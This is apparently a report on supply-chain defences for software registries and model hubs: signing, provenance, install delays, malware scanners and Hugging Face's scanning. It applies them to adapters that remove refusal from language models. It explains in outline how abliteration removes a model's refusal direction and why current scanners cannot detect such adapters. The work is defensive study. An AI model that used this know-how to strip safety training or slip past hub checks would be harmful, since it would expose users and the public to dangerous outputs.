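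Changes over time also suggest that registry policy matters. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and the signing rate fell. In September 2019, Docker Hub began showing more information about where images came from, and signing there rose from early 2020. Publicity about attacks had no such effect. In April 2019, a break-in at Docker Hub forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, yet signing hardly changed. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020, one of the largest software supply-chain attacks in history, had no visible effect on signing at any of the registries. Publishers were not assigned to registries at random, so these comparisons can't prove cause and effect, but they suggest that a hub shouldn't expect news of attacks to increase signing.

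Publishers who had signed once were much more likely to sign again. A file on PyPI had a 1.25% chance of being signed, but a 42.6% chance if an earlier file in the same package had been signed. On Hugging Face, the chance rose from 0.07% to 15.1%. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that the initial effort of setting up signing is the main obstacle. Another possible explanation is that some publishers care more about security and would sign every time, however hard it was to start.

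Hugging Face users made about 2.02 million commits to the sampled models in 2023 and signed about 1,240 of them. Only 296 of those signatures showed as valid. Outsiders couldn't determine why the rest didn't, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' public keys and its engineers declined to share them with the researchers. Even a valid signature covers only one commit, and the same model may also contain unsigned commits. These figures predate the OMS format, which covers a whole folder at once, but that format alone probably won't persuade many hobbyists to sign their adapters. To get adapters signed, a hub would have to require signatures or create them automatically at upload, as the Kaggle prototype does.

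### Provenance records and rebuilding in 2026

Provenance records are easier to produce when a project uses trusted publishing. The project registers its build workflow with the registry, and the workflow then publishes with a short-lived credential, so there is no stored password or token to steal. npm, PyPI and crates.io (the Rust registry) all support trusted publishing.

Adoption is still low across whole registries. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found that between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems had provenance records for their latest release. (For crates.io they counted its trusted-publishing records, which are similar.)

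*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports much higher rates, with provenance records in 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. But this study sampled only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, while the lower figures also include packages that nobody has updated for years. So provenance records are fairly common in active projects and rare elsewhere. An adapter that a hobbyist uploads once is more like the neglected packages.

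A provenance record should also help outsiders repeat a build and compare the result with the published package. Solarin and colleagues tried this with the latest release of each of 34,005 packages. Their program looked for each package's source code, tools and build instructions in public data, then rebuilt the package and compared it with the published one. It accepted three kinds of match: identical bytes, identical contents apart from details such as timestamps, and identical code apart from documentation and other parts that don't run.

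The first two columns of figures below cover packages without provenance records. For the last column, the researchers rebuilt packages that had records, once using the record to find the source code and once ignoring it.

| Registry | Rebuilds that finished | Finished rebuilds that matched | Extra matches from using the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 0.8 percentage points |
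| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 1.5 points |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 3.6 points |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | −0.9 points |

The overall success rate is the product of the first two figures. For npm packages without provenance, it is 0.509 × 0.529, or about 0.27, so an outsider using this program could confirm roughly a quarter of them. The success rate was higher for packages with provenance, but mostly not because of the records, since the program matched nearly as many of those packages when it ignored the records. Projects that adopt provenance seem more likely to have tidier builds.

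The program failed to reproduce packages more often because it lacked information about the original build than because of randomness. When it built the same package twice, it got identical bytes at least 93% of the time on every registry. Solarin and colleagues investigated 134 packages that had provenance but did not match exactly. In 61% of the causes they identified, the original build had used different tool versions, or its workflow had changed the source code or generated extra files. Some provenance records, though genuine, would mislead a reviewer because they named the wrong version of the source. In these cases, the workflow had made further changes after the commit that started it.

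The program's limits partly explain these success rates, and a better program would match more packages. But the sample left out packages with no link to public source code, which made up 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry. Checking an adapter by retraining it would be even harder. The verifier would need a more detailed record than most package publishers now provide, and would have to deal with the rounding differences that Liu and Tsai found.

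### Rejecting releases with weaker evidence

Provenance can also help users notice a stolen account. If a project always publishes through its registered workflow, a release uploaded by hand looks suspicious. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program for installing npm packages, has had an optional setting that blocks any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. The setting ranks trusted publishing above a provenance record alone, and a provenance record above no evidence.

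On March 31, 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's compromised account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library for sending web requests. Earlier versions had come through trusted publishing, but these two had no provenance. According to Santos-Grueiro, pnpm's rule would have flagged both.

The rule also blocks legitimate releases. Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and of 997 packages drawn at random from the most recently updated. With the setting on, pnpm refused 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%). A second random draw a week later gave 9.2%. Packages often failed because of a dependency, so one blocked release could stop many installations. The percentages are therefore uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.0–4.5% for the popular packages and 4.1–11.7%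 for the recently updated ones.

A single release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. In June 2023, semver's maintainers published version 7.5.2, which fixed a vulnerability, with a provenance record. A month later, one of them added the same fix to the older version 6 and published it by hand. pnpm compares releases in order of publication, so it treats 6.3.1 as a possible takeover. In April 2026, the maintainers of another package, uuid, released a security fix for three older versions, two through their usual workflow and one by hand, and pnpm blocked only the last. They republished it through the workflow five days later, and it passed.

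Many users deal with these false alarms by adding exceptions. Of the 4,516 public projects Santos-Grueiro found with the rule turned on, 37.1% exempted at least one release and 994 exempted semver 6.3.1 by name. An exception for one exact version does little harm, but 290 projects exempted whole packages, which is riskier. For example, axios's maintainers had published a legitimate version, 0.30.3, by hand, and pnpm blocked that too. A user who responded by exempting all of axios would have let in the attacker's 0.30.4. Both releases came from the same account and neither had provenance, so the main sign of the attack in the registry's data was the account's email address, which the attacker had changed.

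pnpm could avoid many false alarms by comparing a release only with earlier ones from the same major version. That would let in the semver fix, but it would also let in the attacker's axios 0.30.4. Another option, which pnpm already offers, is to skip the check for releases older than a chosen age. With a limit of a year or less, none of the popular packages failed. Old releases aren't necessarily safe, though, and a malicious one that nobody had noticed would also escape the check.

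The benefits depend on how many packages had provenance before they were attacked. Santos-Grueiro reviewed every npm malware advisory from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 1,654 established packages that attackers had compromised. Only 289 (17.5%) had earlier provenance or trusted publishing for the rule to compare with. The 95% interval is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%, because a few large campaigns account for many of the packages. The share should rise as more projects adopt trusted publishing.

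Across 12 attacks that used stolen accounts or tokens, the rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases. In 15 of those 17 cases, the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence and avoid being flagged. They presumably didn't bother because few users were checking. If the rule became common, I would expect attackers to start adding the evidence.

Such a rule would probably do even less for adapters. It needs earlier releases, and many models have little history. When Schorlemmer and colleagues filtered Hugging Face for models with at least five commits, they kept 128,338 of 559,517, or about 23%, and a commit may only correct the model card. The rule also detects only changes in how the publisher released the file. If Dana published ten versions of her adapter with the same strong provenance, all ten would pass.

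### Malicious releases with valid provenance

Some attackers have published through a project's own trusted workflow. Santos-Grueiro searched advisories and found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages published this way. pnpm's rule flagged none of them, because they had the same evidence as the legitimate releases. Three incidents from the summer of 2026 are examples.

On June 1, someone with access to a compromised maintainer account published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a worm that steals credentials. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the packages had valid SLSA provenance and that npm accepted them through trusted publishing. In August, an attacker released a version of @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, a code generator for web applications, that collected cloud credentials and spread copies of itself to npm, RubyGems and PyPI. Endor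 Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that this release also had valid provenance.

The third incident was part of the GHAPPIER campaign, which the security firm CloudSEK investigated. On September 9, someone used a maintainer's account to publish a malicious version of the npm package @dforge-core/dforge-mcp. It gave the attacker remote control of any computer that ran it, and it remained the latest version for about 35 minutes. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the release had a valid provenance record and would have passed npm's signature check. CloudSEK said, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest".

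The provenance record in the GHAPPIER case was accurate. It is still in Sigstore's public log and identifies the attacker's commit, so investigators can tell after the attack which change to examine. An adapter's provenance record could similarly lead investigators to the dataset that removed refusal, but only after somebody had noticed that the model no longer refused.

These attackers all needed to get into somebody else's project to reach the users who trusted it. Registries can make that harder with better login security and stricter rules about who can start a release. Those measures would not have stopped Dana, because she published from her own account.

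Trusted publishing can also have flaws. The firm Bloom Security discovered that npm identified a project's source repository by its name instead of its permanent ID, so if the owner gave up the name, anyone who claimed it on GitHub could publish new versions of the package (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Bloom identified more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with more than 10 million downloads between them (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). The figure does not measure how many packages attackers took over.

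GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on October 2, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem. npm now cancels a project's link to its trusted publisher if the link is not validated within 48 hours, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). A model hub that adopts trusted publishing should use permanent IDs for both publishers and base models from the start. Otherwise, someone who takes over an abandoned name might inherit users' trust in the previous owner.

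### GitHub's countermeasures

GitHub made a series of changes to npm and to GitHub Actions, its build service, between March and July 2026. Ose and Steindler (2026), in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, describe them, and InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) adds an account of how developers reacted. The main changes for people who publish or install packages are:

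- npm makes an important account read-only for 72 hours after its owner changes the email address or logs in with a recovery code.
- Under staged publishing, which is optional, npm holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor.
- Version 12 of npm's installation program no longer runs a package's install scripts unless the user allows it.
- Dependabot, a service that proposes updates to a project's dependencies, waits three days before proposing a new version.

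The first change might have stopped the axios attack, because the attacker had changed the email address on the maintainer's account. But an attacker who controls an account can leave the address unchanged, as Santos-Grueiro points out in discussing a similar check. Staged publishing could help in cases like GHAPPIER, where access to the source code was enough to publish, because the attacker would also have needed the maintainer's second login factor.

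GitHub advises projects to remove stored passwords and tokens from their build systems, which it considers the most effective single step. Judging by the 12 attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, this would help with about half the problem. Attackers published 20 of the 41 malicious releases with a stolen token alone and the other 21 from accounts they had taken over. Refusing token uploads for the affected packages would have blocked only the first 20.

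Some developers thought GitHub was avoiding a better solution. In an online discussion that InfoQ describes, one critic recalled buying an npm author's expired email domain for eight dollars, which would have let the critic reset the author's password and gain access to a package that about 70,000 companies used. The critic argued that a 72-hour freeze would not have helped and that npm should let authors sign their own packages, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. Someone else replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because few people can publish updates and users get them after a delay. A build system that an attacker controls will sign malicious packages too.

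The reply is the stronger argument because the attackers in the GHAPPIER and Red Hat incidents obtained valid provenance along with their access. Author signatures could still help when an attacker controls the author's account but doesn't have the author's key, which might have been true of axios.

InfoQ also notes that GitHub made the moderate changes automatic, while the strongest protections, trusted and staged publishing, remained optional and unevenly adopted. GitHub has since started to change the defaults. For trusted publishers set up after September 3, 2026, npm allows staged publishing automatically, but projects have to opt in to direct publishing. Given what happened on Maven Central and PyPI, this default will probably have more effect than further advice.

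Of the four changes in the list, only turning off install scripts limits what a malicious package can do once someone installs it. This stops some malware from running immediately, but it would not have stopped the GHAPPIER code, which ran when the user started the program. Adapter weights have no equivalent safeguard, because a safetensors file has no install script to turn off and the model uses the changed weights as soon as someone loads them.

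### Waiting before installing a new release

Waiting before installing new releases was the simplest measure, and it did surprisingly well. In the 12 attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Users who refused to install anything less than a day old would have avoided 36 of the 41 malicious releases, with or without provenance. A seven-day wait would have kept out 40, and the removal time of the other is unknown. pnpm's rule about weaker evidence flagged only 17 of the 41, but those included all five that the one-day wait missed.

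pnpm has had a one-day wait by default since version 11, but in a weak form. If no older version meets a project's requirements, pnpm installs the new one anyway. Users get a strict wait only if they set it themselves. Waiting also has an obvious cost, because it delays security fixes as well as attacks. An organisation with a strict wait needs some way to make an exception when a fix is urgent.

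The 41 releases came from well-documented attacks, which people may have noticed unusually fast. Of the 4,229 malicious npm versions in Santos-Grueiro's larger collection, 76% had a public advisory within a day of publication, 83% within a week and 90% within 30 days. Advisories often appear after a registry has already removed the package, so registries may have caught the malware sooner than these figures suggest. But both collections contain only malware that somebody eventually found. Some attacks never get an advisory, and the GHAPPIER release still had none when CloudSEK published its report 11 days later.

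A wait protects users only if someone else discovers the problem in the meantime. This usually works for packages because security companies scan new releases automatically, even if every ordinary user is waiting. One participant in the discussion about GitHub's changes said that a delay gives scanners time to work. Malware may also be noticed because it contacts a strange server or breaks something. For example, the GHAPPIER attacker's first attempt failed and left the package impossible to install.

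An adapter that removes safety training may not give anyone a reason to investigate. It can write good insurance letters, for example, without contacting any servers or causing errors. Its users may never ask a harmful question, and if they do, the model answers it. To find the problem, someone has to deliberately test whether the model refuses harmful requests, and hubs don't generally do that for new uploads.

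If there is a 1% chance each day that someone tests a particular adapter in this way and reports the result, a one-day wait would catch 1% of safety-removing adapters, a one-week wait about 7% (1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.07), and a one-month wait about 26%. The true chance is unknown, but it is probably much lower for the half of Hugging Face models with fewer than 200 downloads. For these models, a long wait could even reduce the chance of discovery, because the few people who might have noticed the problem would be waiting too.

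A hub could solve this by testing adapters itself. It could hold each new adapter for a day, load it on the base model that the publisher names, ask a set of harmful questions and compare the answers with those of the base model alone. A day should be ample for a short test of one adapter, though the hub would need enough computing power to keep up with all its uploads. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the publisher replaced the weights, because someone could otherwise pass with a harmless adapter and then swap in a harmful one.

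## Tests of malware scanners and human review, on packages and on model files

Some malware scanners examine new packages while users wait, and in tests the best of these catch more than 90% of malicious packages. On a working registry, though, harmless packages outnumber malicious ones by hundreds to one, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more alerts than reviewers have time to check. Hugging Face runs similar scanners on models, but they look for malicious code, and an adapter that only removes refusal contains none.

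### Four ways to scan a package

The simplest scanners apply rules to a package's code without running it. A rule might flag an install script that starts another program, or a link to a suspicious web address. GuardDog, an open-source scanner from Datadog, also has rules that track data through a program, so it can flag a package that reads the computer's name and sends it to a server while ignoring one that only reads it.

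Other scanners run the package in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and record what it does, such as which files it opens and which servers it contacts. This gives evidence of actual behaviour, but it takes longer and reveals only what the package does during the test.

Developers train a learned classifier on packages already known to be malicious or harmless, using measurements such as how often a package's code calls network functions or how many files of each type it contains. The classifier then gives each new package a score, and the user chooses how high a score must be to raise an alert.

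Finally, some tools use a language model to explain what the code does and judge whether that fits the package's stated purpose. One of them, IntelGuard, also gives the model similar examples from a library based on more than 8,000 reports of past attacks.

### Eleven scanners on the same npm packages

Developers usually test scanners on their own collections of malware, so the published results are hard to compare. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on the same 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. Precision, the share of flagged packages that are malicious, ranged from 50% to almost 100%. Recall, the share of malicious packages that a tool flags, ranged from 44% to 99%. The table shows some of the results.

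| Tool | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, reading code only | Rules | 50.4% | 98.7% |
| GENIE | Rules | 99.8% | 46.1% |
| GuardDog | Rules | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| Packj, running the package | Sandbox | 56.8% | 95.5% |
| SAP, decision-tree version | Learned classifier | 99.9% | 65.6% |
| SocketAI | Language model | 98.2% | 44.4% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with a library of past attacks | 98.2% | 93.8% |

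Packj has the highest recall mainly because it flags almost everything. When it analyzed only the code, it flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless packages, or 86%. GENIE uses stricter rules. One of its rules for data theft requires at least three kinds of system information to flow to the same web request, so it rarely flags a harmless package but misses simpler thefts.

Guo and colleagues trace these differences to one problem: malicious and harmless packages call the same operating-system functions. A JavaScript program can use child_process.exec to run an ordinary build script or to give an attacker control of the computer, and the call looks the same either way. A scanner can detect what a package is capable of from its code, but has to infer the package's purpose from other evidence.

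*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two packages from PyPI. A harmless one called gen_wrappers fetches an image from a local server and converts it to text with a standard encoding. A malicious one called gmgeoip reads a system file listing the computer's users, converts it with the same encoding and sends it to a stranger's server. Three leading scanners flagged the harmless package as malicious. Their rules did not account for the difference between an image and a list of users, which a person reading both packages would quickly notice.

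More evidence about purpose helps a great deal. SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same underlying language model in the npm benchmark, yet IntelGuard's recall was 49 percentage points higher. SocketAI asks the model to judge the code alone and then to challenge its own conclusions, which often talks it out of a correct detection. IntelGuard asks it to compare the code with known attacks. (The researchers rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, so the company's commercial service may do better.)

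A scanner also has to read a package's install commands. In 1,362 of the malicious packages (21.2%), the whole attack was in those commands, so tools that analyse only the JavaScript files can't find it.

Learned classifiers can also become outdated. The decision-tree version of SAP caught 87% of malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Guo and colleagues found that malware had become simpler over that period. The average malicious package made 12.5 sensitive function calls in 2021 and 6.8 in 2023, so it looked more like an ordinary package by SAP's measurements. IntelGuard's detection rate stayed above 91% from 2021 onwards.

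In *MALGUARD*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline on PyPI. They trained several detectors on packages from 2021 and 2022. One learned classifier's recall fell from 80% on packages from those years to 53% on packages from 2024. The recall of a detector that used a small language model fell from 91% to 71%. Regular retraining can help, but someone has to keep finding and labelling new malware for it. As new base models and training methods appear, learned detectors for adapter weights would probably need the same upkeep.

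### False alarms on a working registry

Nearly half the packages in the npm benchmark were malicious. The share on a real registry is far smaller, so the same scanner has much lower precision there.

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, ran a learned classifier on 91,949 releases uploaded to PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025, or about 2,485 a day. They identified 216 malicious releases, which is about 6 a day, or roughly 1 in 400.

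Almost all the releases were harmless, so the expected number of false alarms per day is roughly the number of daily releases multiplied by the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags. With 2,485 releases a day, a rate of 0.1% gives about 2.5 false alarms a day, and a rate of 10% gives about 250. The actual counts were close to these estimates.

| False positive rate | False alarms in 37 days | False alarms per day | Malicious releases caught, out of 216 | Share of alerts that were correct |
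|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81 | 2.2 | 92 (43%) | 53% |
| 1% | 781 | 21 | 180 (83%) | 19% |
| 10% | 9,152 | 247 | 196 (91%) | 2% |

At the strictest of these settings, about half the alerts are correct, but the classifier misses more than half the malware. Loosening the setting from 0.1% to 1% catches 88 more malicious releases and adds 700 false alarms, a trade-off many people would accept. Loosening it further to 10% catches only 16 more and adds 8,371 false alarms, more than 500 for each extra detection.

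GuardDog had 97% precision in the npm benchmark, but its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the harmless packages. With the same error rates on PyPI's 2,485 daily releases, it would catch about 5 of the 6 malicious ones and raise about 61 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alerts would be correct. That figure might be higher in practice, because the benchmark used popular packages, which tend to trigger more false alarms than others. But GuardDog might also catch less malware. When Montaruli and colleagues tested it on a collection of PyPI packages, it found only 6.6% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

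Detectors often do worse on live uploads than on research datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, an earlier version of the PyPI classifier caught 95% of the malware in a standard dataset and 68% in an 80-day stream of new releases. Even the live detection rates may be too high. The researchers identified malware from two public databases and by checking the packages their detectors flagged, so they would have counted as harmless any malicious release that both methods missed.

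A company that monitors only the packages it uses can use a more sensitive setting. Over the same 37 days, a large software company's 584 Python dependencies had 1,596 new releases. With the classifier at its 10% setting, the company would have had 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day. None of those packages was attacked during the trial, so the trial doesn't show how many attacks the company would have caught. Similarly, a company that uses a dozen adapters could investigate every suspicious result, while a hub that hosts millions of models could not.

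### Human review and shared audits

PyPI's malware scanner produced more alerts than people could check. The registry started it as a pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the number of false positives. Montaruli and colleagues cite interviews in which the registry's maintainers said they could spend about 20 minutes a week reviewing alerts, at roughly a minute each.

At the 0.1% setting, reviewing the new classifier's false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week, which the researchers present as a good match for that budget. But the maintainers would also have to review the correct alerts, since they can't tell in advance which are correct, and that would add about 17 minutes and put the total over budget. At the 10% setting, the false alarms alone would take almost 29 hours a week.

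Careful review took a little over two minutes per package for the npm benchmark. Three experts with doctorates in the field spent about 287 expert-hours checking 7,787 packages that other collections or security advisories had listed as malicious. They were this fast because GuardDog and another scanner had already marked the suspicious lines, and the experts judged only those. At the same speed, reviewing all of PyPI's new releases would take about 92 expert-hours a day, a full day's work for 11 or 12 people, seven days a week.

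The three experts rejected 1,367 of the packages, or 17.6%, because at least two of them could not confirm any recognisable malicious action. All three agreed on 97.4% of the packages. This suggests that experts can judge package code quite consistently and can correct mistakes by automated systems and earlier researchers.

Developers can also share the work of reviewing packages. Mozilla's cargo-vet checks whether someone a Rust project trusts has audited each outside package it uses. Each audit is a short entry in a public file that names the reviewer, the exact version and the criterion that version met, such as "safe to run" or "safe to deploy". A project can import the audit files of organisations it trusts, so a review by Mozilla or Google can serve many other projects. When a new version comes out, a reviewer can audit only the lines that changed. Projects new to cargo-vet usually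 start with a long list of exemptions for packages they already use, then work through it over time.

Shared audits avoid a lot of repeated work, but they still require judgement because an audit's quality depends on the reviewer. The record-keeping would suit adapters well. cargo-vet lets projects define their own criteria, and a similar scheme for adapters could include "still refuses harmful requests on Qwen3-4B-Instruct". A company could then accept an adapter because three organisations it trusts had each recorded that it met this criterion.

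Reviewing an adapter would be quite different, though. A Rust reviewer reads code and can explain which line is dangerous, but an adapter's reviewer would see hundreds of thousands or millions of numbers. Comparing two versions would show only that most of them had changed. To apply the criterion, the reviewer would have to load the adapter on its base model and ask the model questions.

### Why pickle files can run code and safetensors files can't

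Pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects, is one of the older model formats that can run code when loaded. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter that rebuilds the saved objects. Most instructions do harmless things, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. But one kind imports a Python function by name, and another calls that function with values from the file.

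Legitimate models need these instructions to rebuild complicated objects, but the ordinary interpreter doesn't limit which functions a file can call. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs an operating-system command while the model is loading.

Restricted loaders allow only functions on an approved list, but they can reject harmless models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in PickleBall's own evaluation.

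A safetensors file instead starts with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory. An attacker can choose any numbers and labels, but the format has no instruction for importing or calling a function.

A format that stores data instead of code can still be unsafe. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) studied two other formats, Keras and Skops, that describe a whole model as structured text. They found six vulnerabilities that let a malicious file run code when the loading program turns this text back into program objects. Safetensors avoids this problem by leaving the program out, so the user has to get the code that runs the model from another source, usually a well-known software library, and trust that source.

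Scanners for malicious code in models are still useful because pickle is still fairly common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based model files in 929 (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

### What Hugging Face's scanners check

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time someone commits a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. It combines several scanners:

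- ClamAV is a general malware scanner. Cisco provides an updated version and uses it to scan every public file on the hub.
- Picklescan lists the functions that a pickle file would import and flags dangerous ones.
- A secrets scanner looks for passwords and access keys that publishers have uploaded by mistake.
- Guardian, Protect AI's scanner, looks for pickle, Keras and other exploits, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.
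- JFrog, a software company, looks for models that run malicious code when someone loads them.
- VirusTotal, a service that collects malware-scanning results, has supplied its results since October 2025, as VirusTotal (2025) announced.

All of these look for malicious code or leaked secrets. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine types of model file that the company's product scans, including pickle and GGUF but not safetensors. Omitting safetensors is sensible for a malware scanner, since the format was designed not to contain code.

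Digregorio and colleagues quote figures showing that, by April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. They also cite a three-month monitoring study of the hub that found 91 malicious models. The two counts cover different periods and use different definitions, but the gap suggests that most of the issues were not attacks.

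Tests of the individual scanners support this. Qin and colleagues looked at the hub's results for 8,859 pickle-based files from the popular repositories. The hub had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers checked the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them all harmless. Most were versions of an image-recognition model that used a Python function called getattr to rebuild part of itself. Attackers can misuse the same function. As with npm packages, the scanner detected a capability but not its purpose. The sample probably makes the "unsafe" label look less reliable than it is, because malicious models rarely stay up long enough to become popular.

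Picklescan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25%) in that study, and 29% of those it could scan in a larger collection. Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless models. ModelScan flagged only 4.9%, but it missed 8.4% of the malicious ones and failed to scan a fifth of the files.

The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, works out what a pickle file would do without running it and gives the relevant steps to a language model to interpret. It caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged an average of 7 of the 959 harmless ones. These are very good results, but the same researchers assembled the collection, and DITTO missed 24 of the 92 when it used a different language model.

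Digregorio and colleagues tested the hub's whole system in 2025 by uploading harmless and malicious files with Hugging Face's permission. The hub labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because each contained a custom layer, although the layer did nothing. It labelled two malicious files in the Skops format "Safe" because none of the scanners supported that format. Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue" and JFrog's returned "not a model", and the hub treated both results as signs that the files were safe.

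Hugging Face shows the most severe result from any of its scanners. This helps when only one scanner detects an attack, but a false alarm from one scanner is also enough to mark a harmless model as unsafe. In the npm benchmark, Guo and colleagues combined two scanners in the same way, flagging every package that either GuardDog or Packj had flagged, and precision fell from 97% for GuardDog alone to about 50%.

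Users may take more comfort from scanning than they should. In a small survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 people who had shared or loaded models (73.6%) said they would be more comfortable loading models from a hub with scanners. This is reasonable if they are worried about malicious code, but a user could easily read "Safe" as a claim about the model's behavior, which none of these scanners test. "No malicious code found" would be more accurate, and the hub should label files in unsupported formats "Not scanned".

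### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. A repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter soon appeared on Hugging Face, with OpenAI's description copied almost word for word. The security firm HiddenLayer identified malicious code in the repository on May 7, as described in its report *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

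The malware was in a script called loader.py, stored alongside the model. The copied model card added instructions to download the repository and run either this script or another included file. The script faked loading a model, then downloaded and ran a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. A user who loaded only the weights with a standard library would not have run the script.

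The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The attackers seem to have faked popularity, one of the few clues users have about an unfamiliar publisher. Hugging Face later disabled access to the repository (The Hacker News, 2026).

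Checking the publisher's identity would have protected anyone who knew that the real model came from OpenAI's account. Better scanning could also have helped. Although the script was on a model hub, it was like ordinary package malware in that it contained instructions a program or a person could read.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that contained a nearly identical script. The account uploaded them all on April 24, 13 days before the report, so even waiting a week after upload would not have protected every user. One repository's name advertised an "uncensored" version of a popular model, so people who deliberately look for models without refusals are also targets for ordinary malware. Code scanning protects their passwords as much as anyone else's, but it doesn't affect whether the model will help them with something dangerous.

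### What a scanner finds in an adapter that removes refusal

Suppose Dana makes an adapter that removes refusal, labels it honestly, and uploads it to Hugging Face as a safetensors file with a short configuration file and a model card. ClamAV compares the files with patterns from known malware and finds no match. Picklescan has no pickle instructions to examine, and the secrets scanner finds no passwords. The other scanners look for malicious code and find none. The hub would presumably label the adapter "Safe", which would be correct as far as malicious code is concerned.

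The weights file of an adapter that removes refusal can differ from that of an adapter for insurance letters only in the values of its numbers. A scanner that searches for known malicious text has nothing to match, because removing refusal doesn't require any particular string or sequence of bytes.

Better versions of the four scanning methods would not detect adapters that remove safety training as long as they looked for the same things. Rule-based scanners need function calls to flag. A sandbox would record a program copying numbers into memory without contacting any servers. Learned classifiers for packages use measurements of code, though researchers have also trained classifiers directly on adapter weights.

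A language model might do slightly better because it could read Dana's accurate model card and warn users or alert the hub's moderators. This check would take few resources and be worth doing, but it would work only on publishers who disclose what they have done.

Adapters are harder to judge than packages because their capabilities are hidden as well as their purpose. In a package, a scanner can find the function that sends data to a server, but working out why it is there is difficult. In an adapter, the effect of a single number such as 0.0132 depends on the other numbers and on the base model, which isn't in the file.

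Once someone finds that an adapter removes refusal, a hub can add the hash of its weights file to a blocklist and reject any upload with the same hash. This is quick, gives practically no false alarms and needs no understanding of the weights. It would be useful against people who download a banned adapter and upload it again unchanged under another name, since renaming a repository doesn't change the hash.

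A hash blocklist catches only exact copies. In the Privacy Filter case, which involved ordinary malware, HiddenLayer published the hashes of two versions of loader.py that did nearly the same thing. A blocklist containing only one would have missed the other. With adapters, even routine steps such as merging or quantising change the hash because they produce a new file. Two people who train adapters on the same harmful dataset will also usually get different files, so blocking one does not block the other.

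## Counts of openly published models with safety training removed

Many publishers say openly that they have removed a model's safety training, so researchers can count such models by searching for the words these publishers use. One of the most detailed counts, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers 3,471 original models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies. Users who want a model that refuses harmful requests can filter out these models using the same words. But both methods miss most models whose publishers don't disclose the removal.

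### How 10a Labs counted

The security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything from 15 accounts already known for publishing models with safety training removed. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and produced 17,727 candidate repositories. GPT-5 then classified 30.3% of them as false matches. The remaining 12,360 were originals and compressed copies, plus 547 merged models and 178 datasets.

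An "original" here is a model that someone deliberately altered to stop it refusing. Some publishers fine-tune a model on examples with the refusals taken out. Others use abliteration, which *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes as a method that takes fewer resources and needs no training. Refusal depends on a particular direction in the model's internal activity, and abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer represent that direction.

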